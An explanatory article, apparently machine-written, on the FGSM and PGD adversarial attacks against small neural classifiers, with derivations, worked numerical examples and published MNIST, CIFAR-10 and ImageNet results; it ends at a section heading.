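# FGSM and PGD attacks on small neural classifiers, measured with accuracy and the Matthews correlation coefficient

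## What is a small neural classifier, and what may an attacker change?

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) alter a trained classifier's input to make it misclassify that input. Both use the classifier's gradients and keep every change within a fixed limit, ε (epsilon). An attacked image often looks like the original with faint noise, and people can still recognize what it shows. Researchers use the two methods mainly to measure how far a classifier's performance falls under attack. They usually measure performance by accuracy, and some studies also report the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between the true and predicted classes.

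### The classifier and its loss

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, the input vector x, and returns a probability for each class in a fixed set. The class with the highest probability is the prediction. In a neural classifier, the function is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants called biases, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the result.

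MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, makes a convenient example. It has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, and each image is a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels, or 784 numbers. A network with one hidden layer of 100 units computes its answer in three lines:

h = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

z = W₂h + b₂

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σⱼ exp(z(j))

The last line, the softmax, turns ten scores into ten probabilities that add up to 1. W₁ holds 784 × 100 = 78,400 weights, b₁ holds 100 biases, W₂ holds 1,000 weights, and b₂ holds 10 biases. The network therefore has 79,510 parameters, and θ stands for all of them.

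A small neural classifier here means a network of a few layers, trained on digits, tables or sensor readings. A network that sorts patients into two groups from 30 measurements, with 16 hidden units, has only 530 parameters. The MNIST network that Inkawhich (2018) attacks in the PyTorch tutorial *Adversarial Example Generation* is near the upper end. It has two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, then 128 hidden units and ten outputs. Its layer sizes give 1,199,882 parameters, 98% of them in the connections leading into the hidden units. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, trained a network of the same general design for two passes through the MNIST training set. It classified 98.63% of unaltered test images correctly, a measure called clean accuracy.

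The loss measures how poorly the classifier's output matches the label of one example. The usual choice is cross-entropy, L(θ, x, y) = −ln p(y), where p(y) is the probability the classifier gives to the true class y. If that probability is 0.99, the loss is 0.01; at 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.61. In an example from Hummel and colleagues, the network classified an image of a 7 correctly with a probability of 0.9986, so the loss was 0.0014. After an FGSM attack at ε = 0.15, the network gave the digit 1 a probability of 0.7069, which left at most 0.2931 for the 7 and raised the loss to at least 1.23.

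An attack can raise the loss without changing the prediction. With ten digit classes, the prediction is always correct when the loss is below 0.69, because the true class then has more than half of the probability. It is always wrong when the loss is above 2.30, because the true class then has less than a tenth and some other class must have more. Between those values, whether the prediction is correct depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other nine classes. Attacks use the loss because it changes gradually with the input, so its slope shows which small changes would raise it. The prediction has no useful slope because it stays the same over wide ranges of input and then changes abruptly.

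### Two gradients of the same loss

A gradient lists how fast a quantity changes as each of several numbers changes. The loss depends on the weights and on the input, so it has a gradient with respect to each.

Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which has 79,510 entries in the small network above. The training program averages this gradient over a batch of examples, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with the next batch. Hummel and colleagues used batches of 128 images, which makes roughly 940 updates over their two passes. An attack holds the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input, which has 784 entries, one for each pixel. If the entry for a pixel is 0.8, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.008. Inkawhich describes the attack as using the same machinery as training,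 but to adjust the data so that the loss rises.

The two gradients share most of their arithmetic. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute them, starts at the output with the difference between the ten probabilities and the correct answer (1 for the true class, 0 for the rest). It multiplies this difference by the transpose of W₂ and sets the entries for inactive hidden units to zero. The result is a list of 100 numbers, q. The gradient for the first layer's weights is q xᵀ, and the input gradient is W₁ᵀ q. Anyone who can train the network can therefore compute the input gradient with almost no extra computation.

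Each entry of the weight gradient q xᵀ contains a pixel value as a factor, so a black background pixel in a digit image, with value 0, contributes nothing to the update of its own weights. The input gradient W₁ᵀ q has no such factor, so a black pixel can still have a large entry, and an attacker can raise the loss by turning that pixel slightly grey.

### The perturbation, its limit and its units

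The attacker adds a perturbation δ, with one entry for each value in the input x, so the classifier receives x + δ instead of x. The L-infinity norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest absolute value among the entries of δ. The attacker must keep ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, which allows every input value to change at once, each by at most ε in either direction.

The L-infinity norm measures the largest change to any single pixel, regardless of how many pixels change. If an attacker shifts all 784 pixels by 0.1, the norm is 0.1. If another attacker shifts only one pixel, by 0.5, the norm is 0.5, and a limit of ε = 0.1 excludes the change. By ordinary Euclidean length (the L2 norm), the first change is larger, at 2.8 compared with 0.5. An L-infinity limit therefore suits attacks that make small changes across the whole input.

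Altered values must also stay within the valid range, which is 0 to 255 for an 8-bit pixel. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes the usual method, clipping any value that leaves the range. If pixels are scaled to between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, a pixel of 0.95 can end anywhere from 0.85 to 1. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) calls MNIST images essentially binary, with each pixel roughly ink or no ink. Clipping therefore matters a good deal on MNIST, because a pixel already at 0 or 1 can move in only one direction.

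*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) treats this limit as a stand-in for similarity to the human eye, and adds that the field needs fuller notions of similarity. Goodfellow and colleagues argue from precision. An 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of its range, so a sensible classifier should not respond to changes smaller than that. This argument holds for very small ε, but not for the ε of 0.25 they use on MNIST, which is about 64 grey levels. They justify that value by the ink-or-no-ink character of the images and by people's ability to read the altered digits without difficulty. Inkawhich judges that the noise on MNIST starts to become evident at 0.15 and is quite evident at 0.3, although the digits stay legible. On these images, then, a "small" perturbation is one that leaves the digit readable, even if the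 change is visible.

The number ε has no meaning without the scale of the input. The same 0.1 allows quite different changes:

| Scale of the input | What ε = 0.1 allows | In 8-bit grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels scaled to [0, 1] | A tenth of the full range | 25.5 (25 whole levels) |
| Raw 8-bit pixels, 0 to 255 | A tenth of one level | 0.1, which rounding removes |
| MNIST pixels standardised with a standard deviation of 0.3081 | About 3% of the full range | 7.9 |
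| A standardised column of a table | A tenth of that column's standard deviation | Does not apply |

Standardising a feature means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which makes features with different units comparable. Inkawhich's network takes MNIST pixels standardised with a mean of 0.1307 and a standard deviation of 0.3081, so black becomes −0.42 and white becomes 2.82. Clipping these values to [0, 1] would distort the image even without a perturbation. His code therefore converts each image back to the [0, 1] scale, adds the perturbation, clips, and standardises the result again. Goodfellow and colleagues instead applied ε directly to preprocessed data from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They used ε = 0.1 on data with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so the limit was about a fifth of a standard deviation. In their best-known example, an attack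 on the large image network GoogLeNet, they used ε = 0.007 and equated it with the smallest step of an 8-bit image. That step is 0.0039 on a [0, 1] scale, so GoogLeNet's inputs must have covered a range nearly twice as wide.

For tabular data, ε has to be converted from standard deviations to the original units separately for each column. If systolic blood pressure has a standard deviation of 20 mmHg, ε = 0.1 allows a change of 2 mmHg. If age has a standard deviation of 15 years, the same ε allows a change of a year and a half. A yes-or-no column can't change by a tenth of a standard deviation because it has only two valid values, so an ε on tabular data may describe a change that no real record could contain. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), describes the same problem in computer security, where two groups attacking detectors of malicious traffic and phishing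 found that methods from continuous domains produced infeasible inputs. Even for two image classifiers, an equal ε sets an equal limit only if the inputs share a scale.

### The attacker's position

FGSM and PGD are what NIST calls evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters only the inputs that the model receives after training. Tampering with training examples, their labels or the model's weights is usually called poisoning. FGSM and PGD also assume a white-box setting, in which the attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and weights, and can compute any gradient. In an experiment, the attacker normally also knows the true label of each test input, because computing the loss requires a label.

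Few real attackers know as much about a classifier as a white-box attack assumes. NIST acknowledges that this assumption is very strong and justifies it as a test against the worst case. It also describes a study of a commercial phishing detector in which investigators found 100 adversarial inputs among 4,600 web pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. White-box results are therefore a poor forecast of what a given attacker will do and are more useful as a measure of how fragile the classifier is. An attacker without access to the weights may still train a substitute model, attack it, and send the altered inputs to the real target. This is called a transfer attack.

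An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, so the attacker looks for a permitted δ that makes L(θ, x + δ, y) large, where y is the true class. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a wrong answer t in advance and looks for a permitted δ that makes L(θ, x + δ, t) small. With ten digits, each image has nine possible targets, and some are harder to reach than others. For example, a 4 needs a smaller change to be classified as a 9 than as a 0. With two classes, such as healthy and ill, there is only one wrong answer, so the two attacks have the same goal.

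Mądry and colleagues put the untargeted attack and its main defence into a single expression:

min over θ of the average, over the data, of [ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack on one input with the weights fixed. The outer minimum is adversarial training, which adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even on attacked inputs. The inner problem has many local maxima, so there is seldom proof that an attack found the worst permitted change. A classifier's accuracy under a given attack is therefore an upper bound on its accuracy under the best possible attack at the same ε.

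Inputs of this kind are older than the gradient methods. NIST traces them to work on linear spam filters in 2004 and, in theory, to 1988. The modern literature begins with Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who named "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Biggio and colleagues independently developed a similar gradient-based method in the same year. Szegedy's group ran a targeted attack with no fixed ε, which searched for the nearest image, by L2 distance, that the network would place in a chosen wrong class. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes this as minimising c‖x − x′‖² + L(θ, x′, t) over images x′ with pixels in [0, 1], and trying different values of the constant c until the distance was as small as possible. The optimiser, L-BFGS, takes many steps for each image and each c. The networks attacked included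 fully connected MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 or 200 units (about 90,000 and 199,000 parameters), whose accuracy fell to 0%. The search took so much computation that it was impractical to generate such examples in bulk, for instance during training. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with FGSM, which takes a single step and needs only one input gradient.

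## How does the fast gradient sign method choose its perturbation?

FGSM replaces the loss with a linear estimate made at the original input, then uses a short calculation to find the permitted δ that maximizes this estimate. It does not search for the worst permitted δ directly because a neural network's loss can have many local maxima within the permitted region.

### The linear approximation and its maximum

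Let g be the input gradient at x, with one entry gᵢ for each input value. For a small δ, the first-order Taylor approximation gives

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The first term on the right does not depend on δ, so the attacker only has to maximize the sum of the products gᵢδᵢ, with every δᵢ between −ε and ε.

Each δᵢ appears in one product, and the limit on one input value does not depend on the changes to the others, so the attacker can choose each δᵢ separately. The product gᵢδᵢ can be at most ε|gᵢ|. It reaches that maximum when δᵢ is ε for a positive gᵢ and −ε for a negative one. If gᵢ is zero, no choice of δᵢ affects the estimate, and the convention sign(0) = 0 leaves that value alone. Written for all the values at once, the answer is

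δ = ε · sign(g)

and the estimated loss rises by ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|), or ε‖g‖₁. The sum of absolute values ‖g‖₁ is the L1 norm of the gradient.

Goodfellow and colleagues stated this formula in 2014 as the optimum for the linearised loss. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, derived it as one case of a more general result, which shows that the sign comes from the L-infinity limit. If the attacker instead limits the Euclidean length of δ, the best δ is proportional to g, so values with larger gradients move further. If the attacker limits the sum of the absolute changes, the best δ changes only the value with the largest gradient.

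FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so an input value with a gradient of 0.001 moves as far as one with a gradient of 0.8. Moving the first value this far still adds to the loss, and under an L-infinity limit it doesn't reduce how far the other values can move, because the norm is the size of the largest change.

### The algorithm and its cost

Sen and Dasgupta (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Classification Models*, describe FGSM in three steps: compute the loss, compute its gradient with respect to the pixels, and move the pixels. A program carries out six operations:

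1. Run x through the network to get the class probabilities (the forward pass).
2. Compute the loss, −ln p(y), from the probability of the true class.
3. Work back from the loss through the layers to the input, with the weights fixed, to get g (the backward pass).
4. Replace each entry of g with its sign: +1, −1 or 0.
5. Multiply the signs by ε and add them to x.
6. Clip any value that has left the valid range.

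Clipping can only bring a value closer to where it started, so the result still respects ε.

Inkawhich's code adds the perturbation on the [0, 1] scale, but it can still use the gradient with respect to the standardised pixels. This is because standardising divides every pixel by the same positive number, which changes the size of the gradient but not its sign.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) write in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* that the attack needs one call to backpropagation. In the MNIST network with 100 hidden units, the forward pass and the backward pass to the input each take about 79,400 multiplications. Checking whether the attack worked takes one more forward pass. Since g does not depend on ε, a program that tests several values of ε can compute the signs once and reuse them. Inkawhich's program recomputes them for each value, but still tests seven values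 on 10,000 images, one image at a time, in about two and a half minutes on a graphics processor.

FGSM is fast, but it doesn't search for the smallest change that would cause a misclassification. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe it as designed to be "fast, rather than optimal". Before any clipping, FGSM changes every input value with a nonzero gradient by the full ε, even when half of that would be enough. Even the full change isn't guaranteed to cause a misclassification.

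### A worked example

A logistic classifier is a two-class model with no hidden layer. It computes a score z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … and gives the positive class the probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so it predicts "positive" when z is above zero. The classifier in this example has four inputs on a [0, 1] scale and no bias. The true class is positive and ε = 0.2.

| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 |
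|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | −2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Original input | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Input gradient | −0.30 | 0.60 | −0.15 | −0.45 |
| Perturbation | −0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Attacked input | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The forward pass gives a score of 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.45 = 0.85 and a probability of 0.70. The classifier is right, with a loss of −ln 0.70 = 0.36.

For a positive example, the derivative of the loss with respect to the score is −(1 − p), which is −0.30 here. Multiplying this by each weight gives the input gradient in the table. The gradient's signs are −1, +1, −1 and −1, and multiplying them by 0.2 gives the perturbation. All four attacked values lie between 0 and 1, so none needs clipping.

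The new score is 0.3 − 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.15 = −0.15. The probability of the positive class falls to 0.46, the loss rises to 0.77, and the classifier now predicts "negative".

The score fell by 1, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.2 × 5. Any ε above 0.85/5 = 0.17 would have changed the prediction. The signs matter as much as the size of the step. Of the sixteen ways to move all four values up or down by 0.2, only this one makes the classifier wrong. The next best lowers the score only to 0.05.

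A perturbation proportional to the gradient, scaled so that its largest entry is 0.2, would be (−0.1, 0.2, −0.05, −0.15). It would lower the score only to 0.10, so the prediction would remain correct.

The magnitude of the factor −0.30 affects the size of the gradient but not the signs of its components. If the same classifier had given a positive example a probability of 0.999, the gradient would have been about 300 times smaller, but the perturbation would have been the same.

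### Using a different label

The formula needs a label y, and an attacker can use one other than the true class. In a targeted attack the label is the chosen wrong class t, and the sign in front of ε becomes negative because the attacker lowers this loss:

x′ = x − ε · sign(input gradient of L(θ, x, t))

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, choose the target class t either at random or as the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. The least likely class usually looks unlike the true one. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, targeting it leads to mistakes such as classifying a dog as an aeroplane, whereas an untargeted attack may only make the network confuse two breeds of sled dog.

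With two classes, the targeted and untargeted formulas give the same perturbation. In the worked example, the loss for "negative" has gradient 0.70 × w, and subtracting 0.2 times its sign gives (−0.2, 0.2, −0.2, −0.2) again.

An attacker who doesn't know the true class can use the classifier's own prediction instead. *Low-Pass Image Filtering to Achieve Adversarial Robustness* (Ziyadinov and Tereshonok, 2023) allows for this by defining y as the true class "if available". If the classifier is right about the unaltered input, using its prediction gives the same perturbation as using the true class.

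If the classifier is already wrong, FGSM produces different attacks with the true label and the predicted label. In the worked example, the score of 0.85 would be a mistake if the input belonged to the negative class. Using the true label would then raise the score to 1.85 and make the classifier more confident in its error, while using the predicted label would lower the score to −0.15 and correct the error.

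Using predicted labels can therefore make accuracy under attack look higher, but by no more than the classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs. That limit is 1.37 percentage points for the network that Hummel and colleagues trained, and would be 25 points for a classifier with 75% clean accuracy. Inkawhich's program avoids the difference by skipping inputs that the network already misclassifies and counting them as errors.

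*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* recommends computing the perturbation from the predicted label rather than the true one. A classifier trained on FGSM inputs made with the true label can learn to recognise that label from the perturbation, an effect called label leaking.

### Where the answer is exact and where it is approximate

For a logistic classifier, FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation within the limit. The loss on a positive example is ln(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which always rises as the score z falls, so the δ that lowers the score most also raises the loss most. The score is linear in the input, so the term-by-term argument applies exactly. The score can fall by at most ε‖w‖₁, and δ = −ε · sign(w) achieves this. For a negative example, the same argument holds with the signs reversed.

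The linear approximation gives the right direction but underestimates the rise in loss, because the logistic loss curves upwards. In the worked example, it predicts a rise of ε‖g‖₁ = 0.30, while the loss rises by 0.42.

This result still holds after clipping, because each value ends as far in the harmful direction as the valid range allows, but the score falls by less. If the fourth input had started at 0.1 instead of 0.3, clipping would have stopped it at 0, and the score would have fallen by 0.85 instead of 1.

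Because FGSM is exact for a linear binary classifier, its result can also be calculated without running the attack. The margin m is the score of a positive example, or minus the score of a negative one. Without clipping, the classifier stays correct if and only if m is greater than ε‖w‖₁, and the loss under attack is ln(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − m)). For the worked example, this gives ln(1 + e⁰·¹⁵) = 0.77, as before. Goodfellow and colleagues use an expression of this kind to express adversarial training for logistic regression without generating attacked inputs.

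With three or more classes, FGSM can choose the wrong direction even if every score is linear. Suppose that changing a single input value by δ leaves the true class with a score of 0, gives class A a score of −1 + δ, and gives class B a score of −3 − 5δ. At δ = 0, class A has a probability of 0.26 and class B has a probability of 0.035. The gradient of the loss is therefore 0.26 − 5 × 0.035, or about 0.08, so FGSM increases the input. With ε = 0.8, class A's score rises only to −0.2 and the prediction stays correct. Decreasing the input by 0.8 would have raised class B's score to 1 and caused an error.

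Hidden layers add another source of error. A network whose hidden units compute max(0, ·) is piecewise linear: its scores are linear in the input as long as the same units stay active, and the slope can change when a unit switches on or off. Consider a classifier for two classes with one input x and two hidden units, h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, x − 0.55). Its score is z = 0.53 − h₁ + 4h₂, and the true class is positive. At x = 0.5 the second unit is inactive, the score is 0.03, and increasing x lowers it. The results of an FGSM step depend on its length:

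| ε | Attacked input | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.55 | −0.02 | Wrong |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.43 | Correct |

The longer step passes the point where h₂ becomes active, and after that point the score rises. With ε = 0.2 the attacker could have stopped at 0.55, but FGSM always takes the full step.

The same thing happens in real networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* reports a one-step attack aimed at the least likely class on Inception v3, a large ImageNet network. The network classified 27.2% of images correctly when ε was 8 grey levels and 29.5% when ε was 16. Every perturbation permitted at 8 is also permitted at 16, so the strongest attack cannot do worse at 16.

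FGSM loses less to the linear approximation when the network's scores are closer to linear over a distance of ε. Goodfellow and colleagues plotted the ten class scores of an MNIST network for one image of a 4 while they varied ε along the FGSM direction. The scores changed almost linearly over long stretches, and the predictions stayed wrong over a wide range of ε. This supports the linear estimate for a network with ordinary training, but the plot covers only one image. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* that FGSM works only if the gradient at x predicts the network's behaviour in the surrounding region, and they strongly discourage using it for either attack or defence.

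### The 2014 results on MNIST

Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on several MNIST classifiers with ε = 0.25 and pixel values between 0 and 1. In the table, confidence is the average probability the classifier gave its predictions on the images it misclassified.

| Classifier | Error rate under FGSM | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier with no hidden layer | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
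| Ensemble of twelve maxout networks | 91.1% | Not given |
| Maxout network with adversarial training | 17.9% | 81.4% |
| Radial basis function (RBF) network | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Logistic classifier, 3s against 7s only | 99% | Not given |

In a maxout network, each hidden unit outputs the largest of several linear functions of its inputs. An RBF network gives a class a high probability only near a learned centre point.

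The logistic classifier misclassified 1.6% of the unaltered 3s and 7s. Because its weights are fixed, FGSM adds the same pattern to every 3 and the opposite pattern to every 7, apart from any clipping. To a person, the pattern doesn't look like anything that separates the two digits. The attack reversed almost all of the classifier's answers, whereas removing the information it relied on would have left it guessing randomly, with 50% errors. The softmax classifier also did worse than random guessing, which would be wrong 90% of the time with ten classes.

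The maxout network made slightly fewer errors than the softmax classifier but was far more confident in them. An ensemble of twelve networks gave little protection, and still misclassified 87.9% of the images when the attack used the gradient of only one network.

The RBF network misclassified more than half of the images, but its confidence in those errors was close to zero, compared with an average of 60.6% on unaltered images. Such low confidence could warn a user that something is wrong. The network's error rate is harder to compare with the others because an RBF network is far from linear. A single linear step is therefore a weaker test of it than of the softmax classifier, and a better attack might have found more errors.

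For adversarial training, Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the loss on the original images and the loss on their FGSM versions, which they recomputed as the network's weights changed. The error rate on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the network remained confident in its remaining errors. As a control, they trained a maxout network on images with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel. Its error rate under FGSM was still 86.2%. The random changes were as large as FGSM's, so the improvement came from training on changes chosen to increase the loss. The 17.9% error rate measures resistance only to FGSM, the attack used in training.

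Error rates under FGSM vary among small MNIST classifiers. At the same ε, Inkawhich's convolutional network misclassified 72.8% of the test images, compared with 89.4% for the maxout network. The two networks differ in architecture and training. Inkawhich also clips the attacked pixels to the valid range, and the 2014 formula does not include clipping.

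## What does projected gradient descent do that a single step cannot?

FGSM uses a single gradient, computed at the original input, for the whole distance ε. PGD takes a shorter step, computes the gradient again at the new point, and repeats. The step direction can change as hidden units switch on and off, so an input value can change by less than ε or reverse direction.

### The update and the projection

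Let δₜ be the perturbation after t steps and α the step size, usually a fraction of ε. Each step computes

δₜ₊₁ = Π(δₜ + α · sign(gₜ))

Here gₜ is the input gradient at the current point, x + δₜ. Π is the projection, which leaves a permitted perturbation unchanged and replaces any other with the nearest permitted one. The attack repeats this update K times.

Under an L-infinity limit, projecting means clipping each value separately. The squared distance between two perturbations is a sum with one term per input value, so each term can be treated on its own, as in the derivation of FGSM. Clipping moves any value outside its limits to the nearer limit and leaves the other values unchanged.

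The projection can also enforce the valid input range. With pixels scaled to [0, 1] and an L∞ limit of ε, it clips each altered pixel to between max(0, xᵢ − ε) and min(1, xᵢ + ε), where xᵢ is the original value. An L2 projection instead shrinks the whole perturbation by a common factor when it is too long, so the result for one pixel depends on all the others.

Gradient descent lowers a function by moving against its gradient, but this attack raises the loss L. Raising L is the same as lowering −L, and moving against the gradient of −L means moving along the gradient of L. Mądry and colleagues therefore describe the attack as PGD "on the negative loss function". They use the sign of the gradient because it makes the step size easier to choose. Every value with a nonzero gradient then moves by exactly α before projection.

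### From the basic iterative method to PGD

Kurakin and colleagues introduced the update in 2016 under an earlier name, the "basic iterative method", in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*. They started at the unaltered image, moved each pixel by one grey level per step, and clipped after every step. The number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. They chose this rule so that a pixel could reach the edge of the permitted region with a manageable amount of computation.

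"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" compared FGSM with an iterative method on Inception v3, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. FGSM halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest ε, but raising ε as far as 32 grey levels lowered it little further. The iterative method caused more errors than FGSM for ε below 48, and its finer perturbations left the images' content intact.

In 2017 Mądry and colleagues kept the FGSM update but repeated it many times from random starting points, as an approximate way to find the inner maximum in their min-max expression. On a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, with ε = 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale, accuracy was 27.5% under FGSM, 1.2% under seven steps of PGD and 0.8% under twenty.

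### A step that goes too far

In the earlier example with two hidden units, a long FGSM step went past an error. PGD can avoid this, as another network with one input and two hidden units shows. Near a particular input, this network's margin is

m(δ) = 2 · max(0, δ − 0.4) + 2 · max(0, 0.4 − δ) − 0.2

The classifier is correct while the margin is positive, and ε = 1. At δ = 0, only the second hidden unit is active and increasing δ lowers the margin, so both attacks begin by increasing δ.

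| Attack | δ | First unit | Second unit | Margin | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Correct |
| FGSM | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.0 | Correct |
| PGD with α = 0.2, step 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Correct |
| PGD with α = 0.2, step 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | Wrong |

The classifier is wrong only between 0.3 and 0.5. FGSM steps over this interval and ends with a larger margin than it started with. PGD lands inside it on the second step and stays there, because both units output zero at that point and software normally treats the gradient at such a point as zero.

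With one input, an attacker could also fix FGSM by trying several step lengths in the same direction, but this may fail with two inputs. Suppose the margin is 2|δ₁ − 0.4| + 2|δ₂ − 0.8| − 0.4, which four hidden units can compute. FGSM raises both inputs equally, so the margin never falls below 0.4 at any step length. PGD with α = 0.2 raises both inputs to 0.4, leaves the first there, and raises the second to 0.8. After four steps, the margin is −0.4 and the classifier gives the wrong answer.

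Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, found overshooting in a much larger network. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 images altered by FGSM with ε = 8/255. Around the thirteenth pass through the data, accuracy suddenly rose under FGSM and fell under ten-step PGD. They plotted the network's decision boundaries in a plane containing the FGSM direction. A new boundary had formed along that direction, and a small step now fooled the network more effectively than the full step.

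A network trained on FGSM inputs can look robust if it is tested only with FGSM. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network this way, and it correctly classified 90.9% of images under FGSM, compared with 87.4% of unaltered images. Under seven steps of PGD, its accuracy was 0.0%.

### Keeping the worst point

PGD can also reach a perturbation that fools the classifier and then step past it. In the one-input example, a step size of α = 0.35 moves δ to 0.35, where the classifier is wrong, and then to 0.70, where it is right. The gradient at 0.70 points back to 0.35, so the attack alternates between the two points. If it reports only its last point, it fails whenever the number of steps K is even. With α = 0.6, it alternates between 0 and 0.6 and never reaches a point where the classifier is wrong.

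A program can avoid the first problem by keeping the visited point with the highest loss. This adds little computation, because each step already runs the network at the current point. To measure accuracy, the program should check whether the network misclassified any visited point, since the one with the highest loss may still be classified correctly. For example, the true class may have a probability of 0.40 at one point, with no other class above 0.35. At another point, the true class may have 0.45 while a rival class has 0.50. The loss is higher at the first point (0.92 against 0.80), but the network misclassifies only the second.

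### Random starts and restarts

The basic iterative method always starts at the original input, so repeating it gives the same result. PGD usually begins by drawing each δᵢ at random between −ε and ε. A restart draws a new starting point and runs all K steps again, and an image counts as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly after every run.

Random starts help when the gradient at the original input is uninformative. For the margin 0.5 − max(0, δ − 0.3), again with ε = 1, the hidden unit is inactive at δ = 0, so the gradient is zero and neither FGSM nor PGD can move from there. A random start has a 35% chance of landing above 0.3, and from there PGD can climb to δ = 1, where the margin is −0.2. The chance that every start misses is 12% with five starts and about 0.02% with twenty.

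*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) proves that a random start reduces the expected size of a one-step attack's perturbation. If α = ε, a value that starts on the opposite side of zero from the step's direction ends short of the limit. In a linear region, this lowers the average size of the change from ε to 0.75ε. Accuracy can rise or fall with a random start. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Mądry and colleagues, a small random move before FGSM lowered one network's accuracy from 27.5% to 19.6%, but raised that of an adversarially trained network from 51.7% to 55.9%.

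### How far the steps can reach

K steps of size α can move a value by at most K·α. A value that starts at the original input needs to move at most ε to reach either limit, but one that starts at a random point may need to move as far as 2ε. If K·α is less than 2ε, part of the region is therefore out of reach from some random starts. In that case, if the start is uniformly distributed between −ε and ε of the original value, a given limit is out of reach with probability 1 − K·α/(2ε).

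In the overshoot example, five steps of 0.2 cover a distance of 1. If PGD starts at −0.8, it ends at 0.2, where the classifier is still right. A sixth step would take it to 0.4 and cause an error. Five steps are too few from any start below −0.7, which is 15% of starts.

In some published attacks, the number of steps times the step size is less than 2ε, the full width of the permitted range. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3, so a pixel could move at most 0.4 in a range up to 0.6 wide. This matters less than it seems, because most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1 and have a permitted range only about 0.3 wide. Colour photographs have more intermediate values, so more of their pixels have the full range. The seven-step CIFAR-10 attack used steps of 2 grey levels with ε = 8, so a pixel could move at most 14 levels in a range up to 16 wide.

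Standardised tables often have no valid range that would shorten the distance PGD may have to cover. Alajaji (2025), in *FortiNIDS*, attacked a neural network that detects malicious traffic from 21 features, using ten steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.1. Ten such steps are just enough to move a feature from its original value to either limit, but from a random start a given limit would be out of reach half of the time. Accuracy fell from 98.4% to 85.7% under FGSM and 79.2% under PGD. More steps might have lowered the PGD accuracy further.

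Too few steps can make PGD weaker than FGSM. For the logistic classifier with four inputs, FGSM with ε = 0.2 lowered the score from 0.85 to −0.15. The gradient signs of that classifier are the same everywhere, so PGD starting from the original input moves in the same direction as FGSM. After three steps of 0.05, the score is still 0.10 and the prediction is still correct. The fourth step gives the same result as FGSM, and further steps don't change it.

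Pal and Vidal (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, prove that one step along the gradient is the best attack on a two-class network under an L2 limit if the decision boundary is flat near the input. In their MNIST tests on pairs of digits, average accuracy was 53.3% under the one-step attack and 71.9% under PGD. However, they scored both attacks on linearised versions of the networks, so these figures do not show that PGD is weaker against the original networks.

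On a curved loss, an input value may need to change direction several times, so a reach of 2ε is only a minimum. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli tested their networks with 50 steps of ε/4, a reach of 12.5ε, and ten restarts. *Fast is better than free* (2020) also used 50 steps and ten restarts. Adding more steps of a fixed size eventually stops helping. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) reports higher losses from a version of PGD that adjusts the step size α during the run.

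### What the extra steps cost

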